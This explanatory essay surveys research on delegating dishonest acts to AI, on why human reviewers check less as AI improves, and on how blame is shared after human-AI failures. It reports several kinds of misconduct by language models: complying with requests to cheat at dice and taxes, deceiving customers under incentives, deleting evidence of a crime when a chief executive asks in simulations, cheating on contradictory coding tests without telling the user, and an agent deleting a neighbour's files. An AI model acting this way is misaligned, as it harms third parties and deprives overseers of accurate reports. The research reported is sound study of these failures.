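The difference between human and machine agents was much larger than the difference between the people instructing them. In study 3, the researchers gave the instructions people had written to 975 human agents and to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so they lost money if they refused to cheat. Nearly all agents of both kinds followed instructions to be honest. When the instructions asked for full cheating, 42% of the humans and 93% of GPT-4's responses complied. The gap remained when humans received the instructions meant for machines and GPT-4 received those meant for humans, so the wording does not explain it.

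The tax game showed a similar gap, with 26% compliance among humans and 61% for GPT-4, but the full breakdown is slightly more favorable to GPT-4.

| Response to a request to hide all income | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared everything | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part | 39% | 4% |
| Declared nothing | 26% | 61% |

GPT-4 was as likely as a person to declare the income honestly. But people who complied with a dishonest request often cheated only partially, while GPT-4 nearly always cheated fully. A dishonest employer who replaced a human bookkeeper with GPT-4 would therefore see less partial cheating, but would get honest reports just as often. In the die-roll task, by contrast, the model hardly ever refused to cheat.

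Compliance affects the total amount of wrongdoing even if nobody becomes more willing to ask for it. If 100 people ask an agent to cheat fully at dice, human agents comply with 42 of the requests and GPT-4 with 93. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper, models only this kind of effect, holding people's preferences fixed while AI changes which actions are available to them. Köbis and colleagues add that machines make delegation easier, so people will delegate more often. They also mention that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which would work in the other direction by raising r in the formula above.

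### Warnings, prohibitions and better interfaces

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether added messages, often called guardrails, would stop language models from cheating. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, one was a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and one was a ban on misreporting die rolls "under any circumstances". They placed each message either in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or at the end of the user's request.

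They ran the test on GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Without any message, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating at dice, and the others complied with 98%. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received. The other three still complied with requests to cheat most of the time unless the user's request ended with a flat prohibition. Scientific American reports that the general reminder, which ChatGPT had written from the companies' ethics statements, had a negligible to moderate effect.

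Users who want to cheat will not add a prohibition to their own requests, but an operator's software can add one automatically, as the researchers' software did. This form of care takes little effort, but the operator has to know in advance which kind of cheating to prohibit. A tax-preparation company can easily guess, while a company that sells a general-purpose assistant cannot list every rule its customers might want to break.

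The other remedy is to change what the user sees. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction. The clinic's billing software could replace the "maximise revenue" goal with a list of permitted billing codes, or show the manager what a goal will do before he confirms it. If the screen shows that 40 routine scans will be billed as complex ones, he may find approving them nearly as hard as entering the false codes himself. This is a prediction from the theory, since the experiments did not test such a preview.

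They also suggest keeping the option not to delegate, or even making it the default. After trying all three methods, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and tax studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. But these tasks took a few minutes, and people may feel differently about software that saves them a day of work.

### Newer models

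The four models are now old. The researchers accessed them in January 2025, and the newest, Llama 3.3, came out in December 2024. Later studies of newer models cover related questions but don't repeat the die-roll experiment, so they cannot show whether today's models would comply as often.

Some studies examine whether models deceive when they have an incentive to do so but no instruction. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested language models as bargaining agents and found strategic deception. It warns that this could occur in practice when people train agents to maximise financial return. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested agents that serve customers on a company's behalf. To rule out honest mistakes, the test first checks that the agent knows what the customer is entitled to, then gives it an incentive to deny the entitlement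 and counts the false claims. The rate of deception varied substantially across 18 models and between subject areas, and training for honesty reduced it.

These results matter for deniability because an operator can benefit from a lie it never requested. If a company tells its agent to keep refunds low, the agent may make false statements about refund rights without any manager having to write them. Whether it does seems to depend heavily on which model the company chose.

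*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and pointed out the contradiction in 238 of them. Three other models cheated in 264 attempts between them, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of those. Nobody asked the models to cheat, so the study did not measure whether they comply with requests to cheat. The results suggest that dishonesty varies between language models, and that choosing which model to use is part of taking care when delegating.

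### Sharing the decision with a machine

Many AI systems make decisions jointly with people instead of making them alone. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) studied this arrangement in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, using a dictator game in which some participants decided jointly with another person and others with a computer. The type of partner made no detectable difference to how responsible or guilty participants felt, and only a small and statistically insignificant difference to what they chose.

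This agrees with the finding that people asked machines and humans to cheat at dice about equally often. In both cases, having a partner in the decision may change behaviour, but whether the partner is human hardly matters. However, a null result in one laboratory game cannot rule out a modest effect, and a computer in a 2019 experiment is a much less convincing partner than a current chatbot.

Delegating to machines can also make people behave better. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied a game in which members of a group contribute to a common fund and risk losing their remaining money if the fund falls short. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when members delegated their contributions to artificial agents. An agent that follows a plan cannot abandon it out of fear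 or to retaliate when someone else contributes too little. Unlike in the die-roll task, generosity in this game can benefit the giver, because everyone risks losing money if the group fails. Delegation may help people do what is in their interest, whether that means keeping to a cooperative plan or cheating.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite work by Cohn and others, who found that people cheat about three times more when they interact with a machine instead of a person. People in that research were lying to the machine, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave when instructing a machine to lie.

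### From a few cents to serious harm

The experiments on people's willingness to cheat used very small stakes. In the die-roll task, a participant could cheat the researchers out of at most 25 cents. Cheating in the tax game took money from a charity that participants said they strongly supported, which makes it a better test of harm to others, but the sums were still small. In Hamman and colleagues' laboratory study, recipients lost real money to other participants. None of these experiments let anyone cause an injury or a large financial loss through a machine.

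Köbis and colleagues point to larger cases. A ride-sharing algorithm prompted drivers to relocate, creating artificial shortages that raised fares. The US Justice Department sued over a rental-pricing algorithm, alleging that it fixed prices. These cases suggest that a vague instruction to pursue profit can seriously harm other people. They do not show that delegation made the managers more willing to cause harm, because nobody knows what the same managers would have done without the software.

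It is unclear whether delegation has a stronger or weaker effect as the harm grows. People feel more moral reluctance about serious wrongs, so delegation has more reluctance to remove. But they also find it harder to stay vague about such wrongs. The clinic manager can tell himself that he has no idea how the billing agent reaches its revenue target, but he would find that harder if the only way to reach it were to cancel patients' treatment.

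There is more evidence about whether machines will carry out serious wrongs on request, though all of it comes from simulations. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) had 16 models monitor messages at a fictional company and told them to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, had gone to confront the chief executive, and was now bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then asked the model to delete everything the employee had sent that day. Each model was tested ten times. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and 12 of the 16 did so at least half the time. GPT-5.2 refused and tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs.

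Claude 3.5 Sonnet never deleted the messages, although it had complied with 98% of requests to cheat at dice. Llama 3.3 complied with most requests in both settings. Willingness to tell a small lie therefore doesn't reliably predict what a model will do when someone is in danger, so an operator would have to test for both. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different instructions and ten runs is a small sample.

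Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated a fraud by a company founder. Some newer models never altered company records to hide the evidence, while one did so in all 20 runs. These results cannot be used to rank the models, because the scenario was designed to find failures and Anthropic, whose own models were among those tested, published the study on its research blog.

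The size of the stakes may affect models as well as people. *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* describes a short project in which GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 deceived more often as the amount of money involved rose, and were more likely to lie to avoid a loss than to win an equal gain. Newer models recognised the test too often to give reliable data. The same problem may affect the other simulations, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in a real situation.

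## Why human reviewers check less as AI systems become more accurate

An operator that worries about a dishonest or careless AI system will usually have a person check its work. These checks are a form of care, and they find problems less often as the system improves.

### The reviewer's calculation

Suppose the clinic pays its physician a bonus, b, for every scan whose final report is correct. The AI system is right with probability a. When it is wrong, she catches the error with probability q(e), where e is her effort, and that effort costs her c(e) in time and fatigue. The final report is correct if the system was right or if she caught its mistake, so on average she gains

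b × [a + (1 − a) × q(e)] − c(e).

She collects the bonus on the scans the system reads correctly whether she looks at them or not. Her effort matters only for the rest, a share of 1 − a. She therefore works up to the point where a little more effort adds as much to her expected bonus as it costs her:

b × (1 − a) × q′(e) = c′(e).

Here q′(e) and c′(e) are the extra chance of catching an error and the extra cost from slightly more effort. The reviewer's effort depends on the bonus and the system's error rate only through their product. If accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the clinic has to offer ten times the bonus to get the same effort.

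A fictional example illustrates the effect on the reports. Effort, e, ranges from 0 to 1, catches a share e of the system's errors, and costs $1.25 × e² per scan. The bonus is $20.

| System's accuracy | Share of its errors the physician catches | Wrong final reports | Bonus needed for her to catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 2% | $20 |
| 95% | 40% | 3% | $40 |
| 99% | 8% | 0.9% | $200 |

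Replacing the 90% system with the 95% one makes the final reports worse, because the physician's effort halves when the system's error rate does. At 99% the reports are better than before, but her checks contribute almost nothing to their accuracy. The clinic pays her nearly $20 a scan for checks that prevent about one wrong report per 1,250 scans.

Checking less can be reasonable, because a check prevents less harm when the system is very accurate. Suppose a wrong report does $1,000 of harm on average (most errors are much smaller than a missed tumour). With these costs, full effort is worthwhile for society as a whole until the system is right 99.75% of the time. The physician, whose own stake is $20, starts to reduce her effort too early, once the system is right more than 87.5% of the time.

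### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational organisation may respond by delaying a better system, dropping the reviewer and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It may do so even when a good system with an attentive reviewer would give the best results.

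Changing the form of the bonus doesn't solve the problem if pay depends only on which final answers were correct, as Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If the reviewer earns a fixed sum per correct answer, the expected pay needed to keep her checking grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy. The same holds if a manager checks only a random sample of her answers. More elaborate rules, such as rewards for passing a threshold or for agreeing with other reviewers, might slow the growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as the system approaches perfection. When the system is almost never wrong, a diligent reviewer and one who approves everything hand in nearly identical lists of correct answers, so under any rule based on those lists they differ very little in pay.

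The proof assumes that payments cannot be negative, and I think this assumption matters. If the clinic could pay a flat wage and fine the physician $200 for every wrong report, she would catch 80% of the 99% accurate system's errors, and the fines would cost her only 40 cents a scan on average. But few employees would accept such a contract, and the fine would have to keep growing as the system improved, eventually beyond what the physician could pay. Professional discipline and the blame reviewers receive after an accident may work as rough substitutes for fines.

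### Planting errors for the reviewer to find

Yin and colleagues propose to stop relying on the system's own errors. In the clinic, their method would work like this:

1. For each scan, software decides at random, with a small probability ρ, whether to make it a "sentinel", a test item whose correct reading the clinic already knows.
2. On a sentinel, the software shows the physician a wrong result. On every other scan she sees the system's real output. She knows how common sentinels are but not which scans they are.
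3. The clinic pays her a bonus for each sentinel she corrects, and no bonus for other scans.
4. She has to choose her effort without knowing what kind of scan she is looking at, so she sets it by ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e).

With sentinels on 5% of scans and a $40 bonus for each one corrected, the physician in the example catches 80% of errors, and the bonuses cost the clinic an average of $1.60 per scan. Neither figure depends on the system's accuracy, so both are the same at 90% and at 99%. An ordinary accuracy bonus would cost almost $200 per scan at 99% accuracy.

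An organisation can make sentinels, or planted errors, by altering the system's output or by reusing its past mistakes. Altered outputs are easy to produce in bulk, but reviewers may learn to recognise them if they don't resemble the system's natural errors. Past mistakes are authentic, but the supply is limited and shrinks as the system improves. In medicine, the software must also intercept any sentinel the physician misses before it reaches a patient's file. Reviewers who get better at finding planted errors may not get better at finding the kinds nobody thought to plant.

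The evidence for the method is so far mathematical. Yin and colleagues tested it on existing data and estimated that it cut the budget needed for a given level of precision by about 80% for survey data and 70% for protein data. But they assumed how reviewers would respond to pay instead of observing real reviewers.

Bastani and Cachon's remedy is a system that is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others. Suppose the 99% system makes all of its mistakes on the tenth of scans that come from the old scanner, where it is right 90% of the time. If the physician knows this, she can skip the other scans and check the old scanner's as carefully as she would with a 90% system. The original $20 bonus is then enough, and the share of wrong reports falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. She can target her checking this way only if the developer tests the system on old scanners and tells the clinic the results.

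### An experiment with recruiters

The best-known early test of these ideas is Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 résumés each for a software job and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which decisions were correct. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, averaging about $40, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

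Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to review résumés with no AI or with one of three systems, and told them how accurate each system was. One was almost always right, one was right about 85% of the time, and one about 75%. The first 12 résumés were for practice, with feedback. The results come from the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Recruiter's help | Followed the advice | Correct decisions | Time per résumé |
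|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| 75% system | 53% | About 75.4% | About 30 seconds |
| 85% system | 74% | About 74.4% | About 19 seconds |
| Near-perfect system | 85% | About 84.8% | About 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker system spent about ten seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85%-accurate system, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Dell'Acqua concludes that good AI can make people less attentive and that a firm may do better with a worse system.

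The results only partly support the conclusion that more accurate AI makes recruiters less careful. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters with no AI, so it would be more accurate to say that the weaker system increased their effort than that the better one reduced it. Clicks on the résumé, the other measure of effort, hardly differed. The one-point gap in correct decisions between recruiters using the two imperfect systems could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The weaker system had a clearer advantage on a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

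Recruiters who had the 85% system were right about 74% of the time, but they would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. On balance, they lost accuracy by overriding good advice, and more checking of the same quality would not obviously have helped. With the 75% system, recruiters with more hiring experience improved by about three points and the others by almost nothing. With the near-perfect system, the experienced recruiters gained less than the others because they kept trusting their own judgment.

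### Less effort but better answers

Later work also finds that people put in less effort when the AI is confident, but suggests that this sometimes matters little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true or false. Some were shown OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model rated it as certainly true than when it gave a 50% chance. Seeing the estimates still raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, because the information helped more than the reduced effort hurt.

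GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3%, slightly better than people did when they had the final say. Much of the reason was that participants were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The best arrangement let the model decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, which brought accuracy to 74.9%. Hiding the model's assessment from people in those cases made almost no difference (74.7%). Agarwal and colleagues then estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best design would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than full automation.

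The harm done when a reviewer checks less depends on how much she could have contributed. Untrained participants checking encyclopaedia-style facts have little information that the model lacks, but a physician who has examined the patient may have a good deal.

A person reviewing an AI agent has to judge a long series of actions instead of one answer. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked an agent that operates a computer. When participants read the usual list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors with large consequences. People using a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. This is worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

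Making checks easier may still be worthwhile. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports studies in which people engaged more with the AI's output when verifying it took less effort, or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them. These changes in c(e) and in the stake both affect effort as the equation predicts. The paper warns that nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that work on their own for long periods.

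### Low effort, automation bias and lost skill

A reviewer may miss an error because she decided that checking was not worth the effort, because she trusted the system too much, or because she can no longer recognize what is wrong. These causes look the same from outside but need different remedies.

The physician in the example reasons correctly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies workers like this, who know exactly how good the AI is and still check less than their employer would like. In its illustrative case, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. In the paper's model, a worker does best by delegating either every task or none, so a tiny difference in her ability to spot errors can lead her to switch from doing the work herself to delegating all of it, with or without checks. If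 the model is right, a manager can't assume that two reviewers of nearly equal skill are equally careful.

Automation bias is different because the reviewer's judgment is wrong. She may believe the system is better than it is, or give its recommendation more weight than contrary evidence in front of her. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite a 2023 study in which incorrect AI results led radiologists away from decisions they would otherwise have got right. They also model a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, total output rises as the AI improves, because she moves the effort she saves to other projects. If she overrates the AI, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range a better AI lowers total output.

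This seems to conflict with the table above, where a well-informed physician lets the reports get worse. The two models differ in who bears the loss. Qi and Wang's worker cares about total output, so the worker chooses badly only when holding false beliefs. The physician has accurate beliefs but bears only a small share of the loss. Showing the system's true error rate to Qi and Wang's overconfident worker would fix the problem, but showing it to the physician would change nothing.

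People can also continue to misjudge AI tools after using them. Qi and Wang describe a randomised experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards the developers still believed they had saved time. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown finding may be out of date.

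Low effort may not fully explain why reviewers check less, since paying for accuracy did not clearly help in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Human raters without AI help were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could be chance. With AI help, a bonus neither raised accuracy significantly nor reduced over-reliance. Perhaps the raters were already trying about as hard as they could, or perhaps more effort did not make them better at spotting errors. Either would limit what the sentinel scheme can achieve, since it also pays people to try harder.

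Even a motivated and unbiased reviewer has limits. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so the few errors an accurate system makes are also the hardest to find. Sentinels might also help here by making errors less rare. A higher volume of decisions can also outweigh better accuracy. If AI triples the number of applications that reach a government agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

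When reviewers lose skill, the same effort catches fewer errors. The clearest recent sign of this comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it for other patients. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, and other things may have changed over the same months. If the effect is real, a larger bonus would not bring the skill back, and a clinic that wants a useful reviewer would have to make sure she regularly reads scans without AI.

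### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

An alternative to paying reviewers is to make them explain themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), gave participants a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss a problem because the aid gave no alert, and less likely to follow the aid's instruction when other instruments contradicted it. Accountability for other parts of the task did not bring the same benefit.

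The result fits the earlier point that people have a reason to think about a decision they may have to explain. But it comes from a laboratory, where the experimenters could see exactly what each participant had done. An employer often sees only the reviewer's signature, and AI is making it easier to fake convincing evidence of a check.

Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, analyses this problem in academic peer review, where journals ask researchers to judge one another's papers for little or no pay. In the model, reviewers differ in conscientiousness, and the less conscientious ones decline because writing a report is too much work. Once AI can write a plausible report, they accept and submit one without reading the paper. Above a critical level of AI ability, the number of willing reviewers jumps and the share who do real work drops, so editors receive more reports and learn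 less from them. Hakobyan recommends that journals invest in detecting such reports and, because detection makes authors compete harder on polish, accept more papers to compensate them. The result is theoretical, but what it shows about reviewers' behaviour carries over easily to medicine. If software can draft a physician's "independent assessment", a required written assessment no longer shows that she looked at the scan.

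### Drivers who supervise their cars

Drivers of partly automated cars are a useful comparison because they bear much of the harm from their own inattention. The car steers and keeps its distance, while the driver must watch the road and take over if something goes wrong. If reviewers were inattentive only because others bear the harm from their mistakes, we would expect these drivers to stay alert.

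Drivers do not reliably stay attentive as they get used to cars that do some of the driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, followed 20 volunteers for a month in a study it published in 2020. Drivers whose cars could keep to the centre of the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. The sample is tiny, but the reviewer's equation would predict this change as drivers learn how rarely the car needs them. Automation bias could also explain it, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. In later work on Tesla's Autopilot, the institute found that drivers learned the timing of the car's attention warnings and adjusted to it. They responded quickly to the warnings, but this does not show that they were watching the road.

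Attention reminders in cars check for a sign of attention, such as a hand on the wheel. It is much harder to fake noticing a sentinel, which is an error planted to test whether the person is checking, but nobody can safely plant steering errors on a public road.

### What the law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires operators to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

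These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, so it would be the relevant one for the clinic.

Article 14 is mainly about whether the reviewer is able to check, and has little bearing on whether she has a reason to. A physician could have excellent training, a clear display and a stop button, and still find that a check is worth 20 cents to her. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait", and reminding the physician about automation bias would not change what the check is worth to her.

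Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He adds that the policies give agencies and the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt faulty systems and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to democratic review.

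The experiments above support Green's doubts about people as a final check on everything, but they are more favorable to narrower roles. In the fact-checking study, people who saw only the uncertain cases added a modest 1.6 percentage points to what GPT-4o achieved alone. A defender of Article 14 can also reply that it requires effective oversight, not merely somebody's presence, and that Green's criticism applies best to rules that a signature would satisfy. The British requirement that a person sign every X-ray report is closer to that kind. Green's alternative also has an incentive problem, because an agency that wants a system will be tempted to find that its oversight works.

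Much depends on what regulators accept as proof that oversight is effective. Records of how often reviewers overrode the system would not be enough, since few overrides could mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers are not checking. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch would be a more direct measure. If a clinic's physicians caught only 8% of planted errors, the clinic could hardly call their oversight effective, even if a physician had signed every report.

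## Whom people blame when a human and an AI system fail together

When a report misses a tumour, the patient's lawyer will start with the physician who signed it, however little time she had and whatever the AI system contributed. If the blame stops with her, the developer and the clinic bear less of the loss and have less reason to be careful.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this pattern in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. Elish argues that a person can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over the system. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

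One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators believed the valve was shut because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts nevertheless blamed the accident on operator error.

A person is in a moral crumple zone only if they get more blame than their control over the outcome warrants, which is often hard to judge. Being blamed is not enough, since a night watchman who falls asleep deserves some blame.

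### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, had been looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the federal government, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, and had cut the number of staff in each test car from two to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

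An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could probably have braked in time if she had been watching the road. But people who supervise a car that rarely needs them tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had removed both the colleague and the braking system that might have made up for her inattention. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who had the least say over those choices, while Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family.

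### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Tesla case, a jury had to weigh the conduct of both the driver and the company. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's partly automated driving system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

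In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The jurors set the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million (Reuters, 2025). McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so the verdict did not require him to pay the rest. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million.

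The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. They also objected to the name, which overstates what the car can do. Tesla blamed the driver alone. In a statement reproduced by the blog Cases of Note (2025), it said that his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot.

Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has also claimed that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, 2026). If that means three times Tesla's own $42.6 million, the total would fall to about $170 million. The appeal was still open in November 2026, when Tesla asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate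 $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The jury gave the driver the larger share of fault, but he was hardly a scapegoat, since he had taken his eyes off the road at 62 mph. Tesla had half as much fault but owed more than the victims' entire assessed loss. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, and in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing from Tesla. In this case, where the victims were bystanders, the same split of fault accounted for $42.6 million of what Tesla owed.

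### What mock jurors do with the machine's share

Neither case shows what share of the fault the public would have given to the software, because courts can assign fault only to people and organisations. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what happens to that share. They recruited 199 American adults online as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories in which an AI system is involved in a $100,000 loss.

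In one story, a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website, and it deletes the files of a neighbour who shares the server. In another, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduces passages for strangers. In a third, a scammer uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In a fourth, a man with kidney disease follows a friend's fasting advice alongside an AI-written diet. Each of the four stories has a victim, a user and one company that both developed and operates the system.

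The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. Participants then divided the fault again among the other three.
3. Participants learned legal rules that turn fault into money, and a calculator showed who would owe what as they divided the fault once more.

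In phase 1, 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one of their two stories. Participants did so in nearly 40% of answers about the deleted files and nearly 40% about the leaked novel, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet, where the company's product had played no proven part in the harm. One participant gave the agent that deleted the files 65% of the fault and the company none, because the agent had not checked with anyone first.

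In phase 2, those people had to assign the machine's share of the blame elsewhere. Three participants who had given identical answers about the leaked novel in phase 1 reassigned it in different ways.

| | Victim | User | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, all three participants | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| Phase 2, participant A | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
| Phase 2, participant B | 12% | 41% | 47% | – |
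| Phase 2, participant C | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

Whether B moved fault away from the company depends on the standard of comparison. If a company should answer for everything its system does, as an employer answers for an employee, the whole 15% belonged to the company, and only A assigned all of it there. By that standard, fault moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers (73%) that had blamed the AI system.

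But B only removed the machine and scaled up the other shares in proportion, which is how American law usually treats the share of a party that cannot pay. If proportional scaling is the standard, B shifted no blame, and the count falls to 26 answers out of 95, or 27%. (Two answers had given the AI system all the fault, so they left nothing to scale.) The range from 27% to 73% therefore reflects disagreement about who should answer for the machine, and a larger sample would not narrow it. The 27% figure is better evidence that people turn against users and victims, while the 73% figure shows how often the company escapes part of the machine's share.

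If each party pays only for its own fault, the company owes $55,000 under A's answer and $30,000 under C's. The victim bears $10,000 of the loss under A's answer and $25,000 under C's.

Learning the legal rules changed little. Only 10 of 258 answers in phase 3 crossed a legal threshold that would have changed who could collect, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to entitle the victim to compensation, and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could let victims collect the whole award from any careless company or user (joint and several liability) without many jurors inventing fault to exploit the rule. They acknowledge that this would not help where fault had moved to the victim.

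The participants were all college graduates who worked alone and read one paragraph per story, whereas real jurors hear testimony and argue with each other. The figures on how participants reassigned fault come from only 74 people. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI system still on the list, so some participants may have reassigned fault simply because they changed their minds. Some of the reassignment may also have been justified. The neighbour who lost his files had ignored two emails recommending backups, and a participant who raised his share of the fault may have been correcting an earlier underestimate. None of the stories includes a reviewer, the person Elish was most concerned about.

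### The user, the AI system and the developer

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about one crime, the hacking of bank accounts, and varied who had decided to commit it. Participants rated each party's causal role and blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

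| Who decided what | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells the AI system to hack banks, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| A user tells it to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI system chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI system tells a person to hack banks, and the person does | 87 | 57 |
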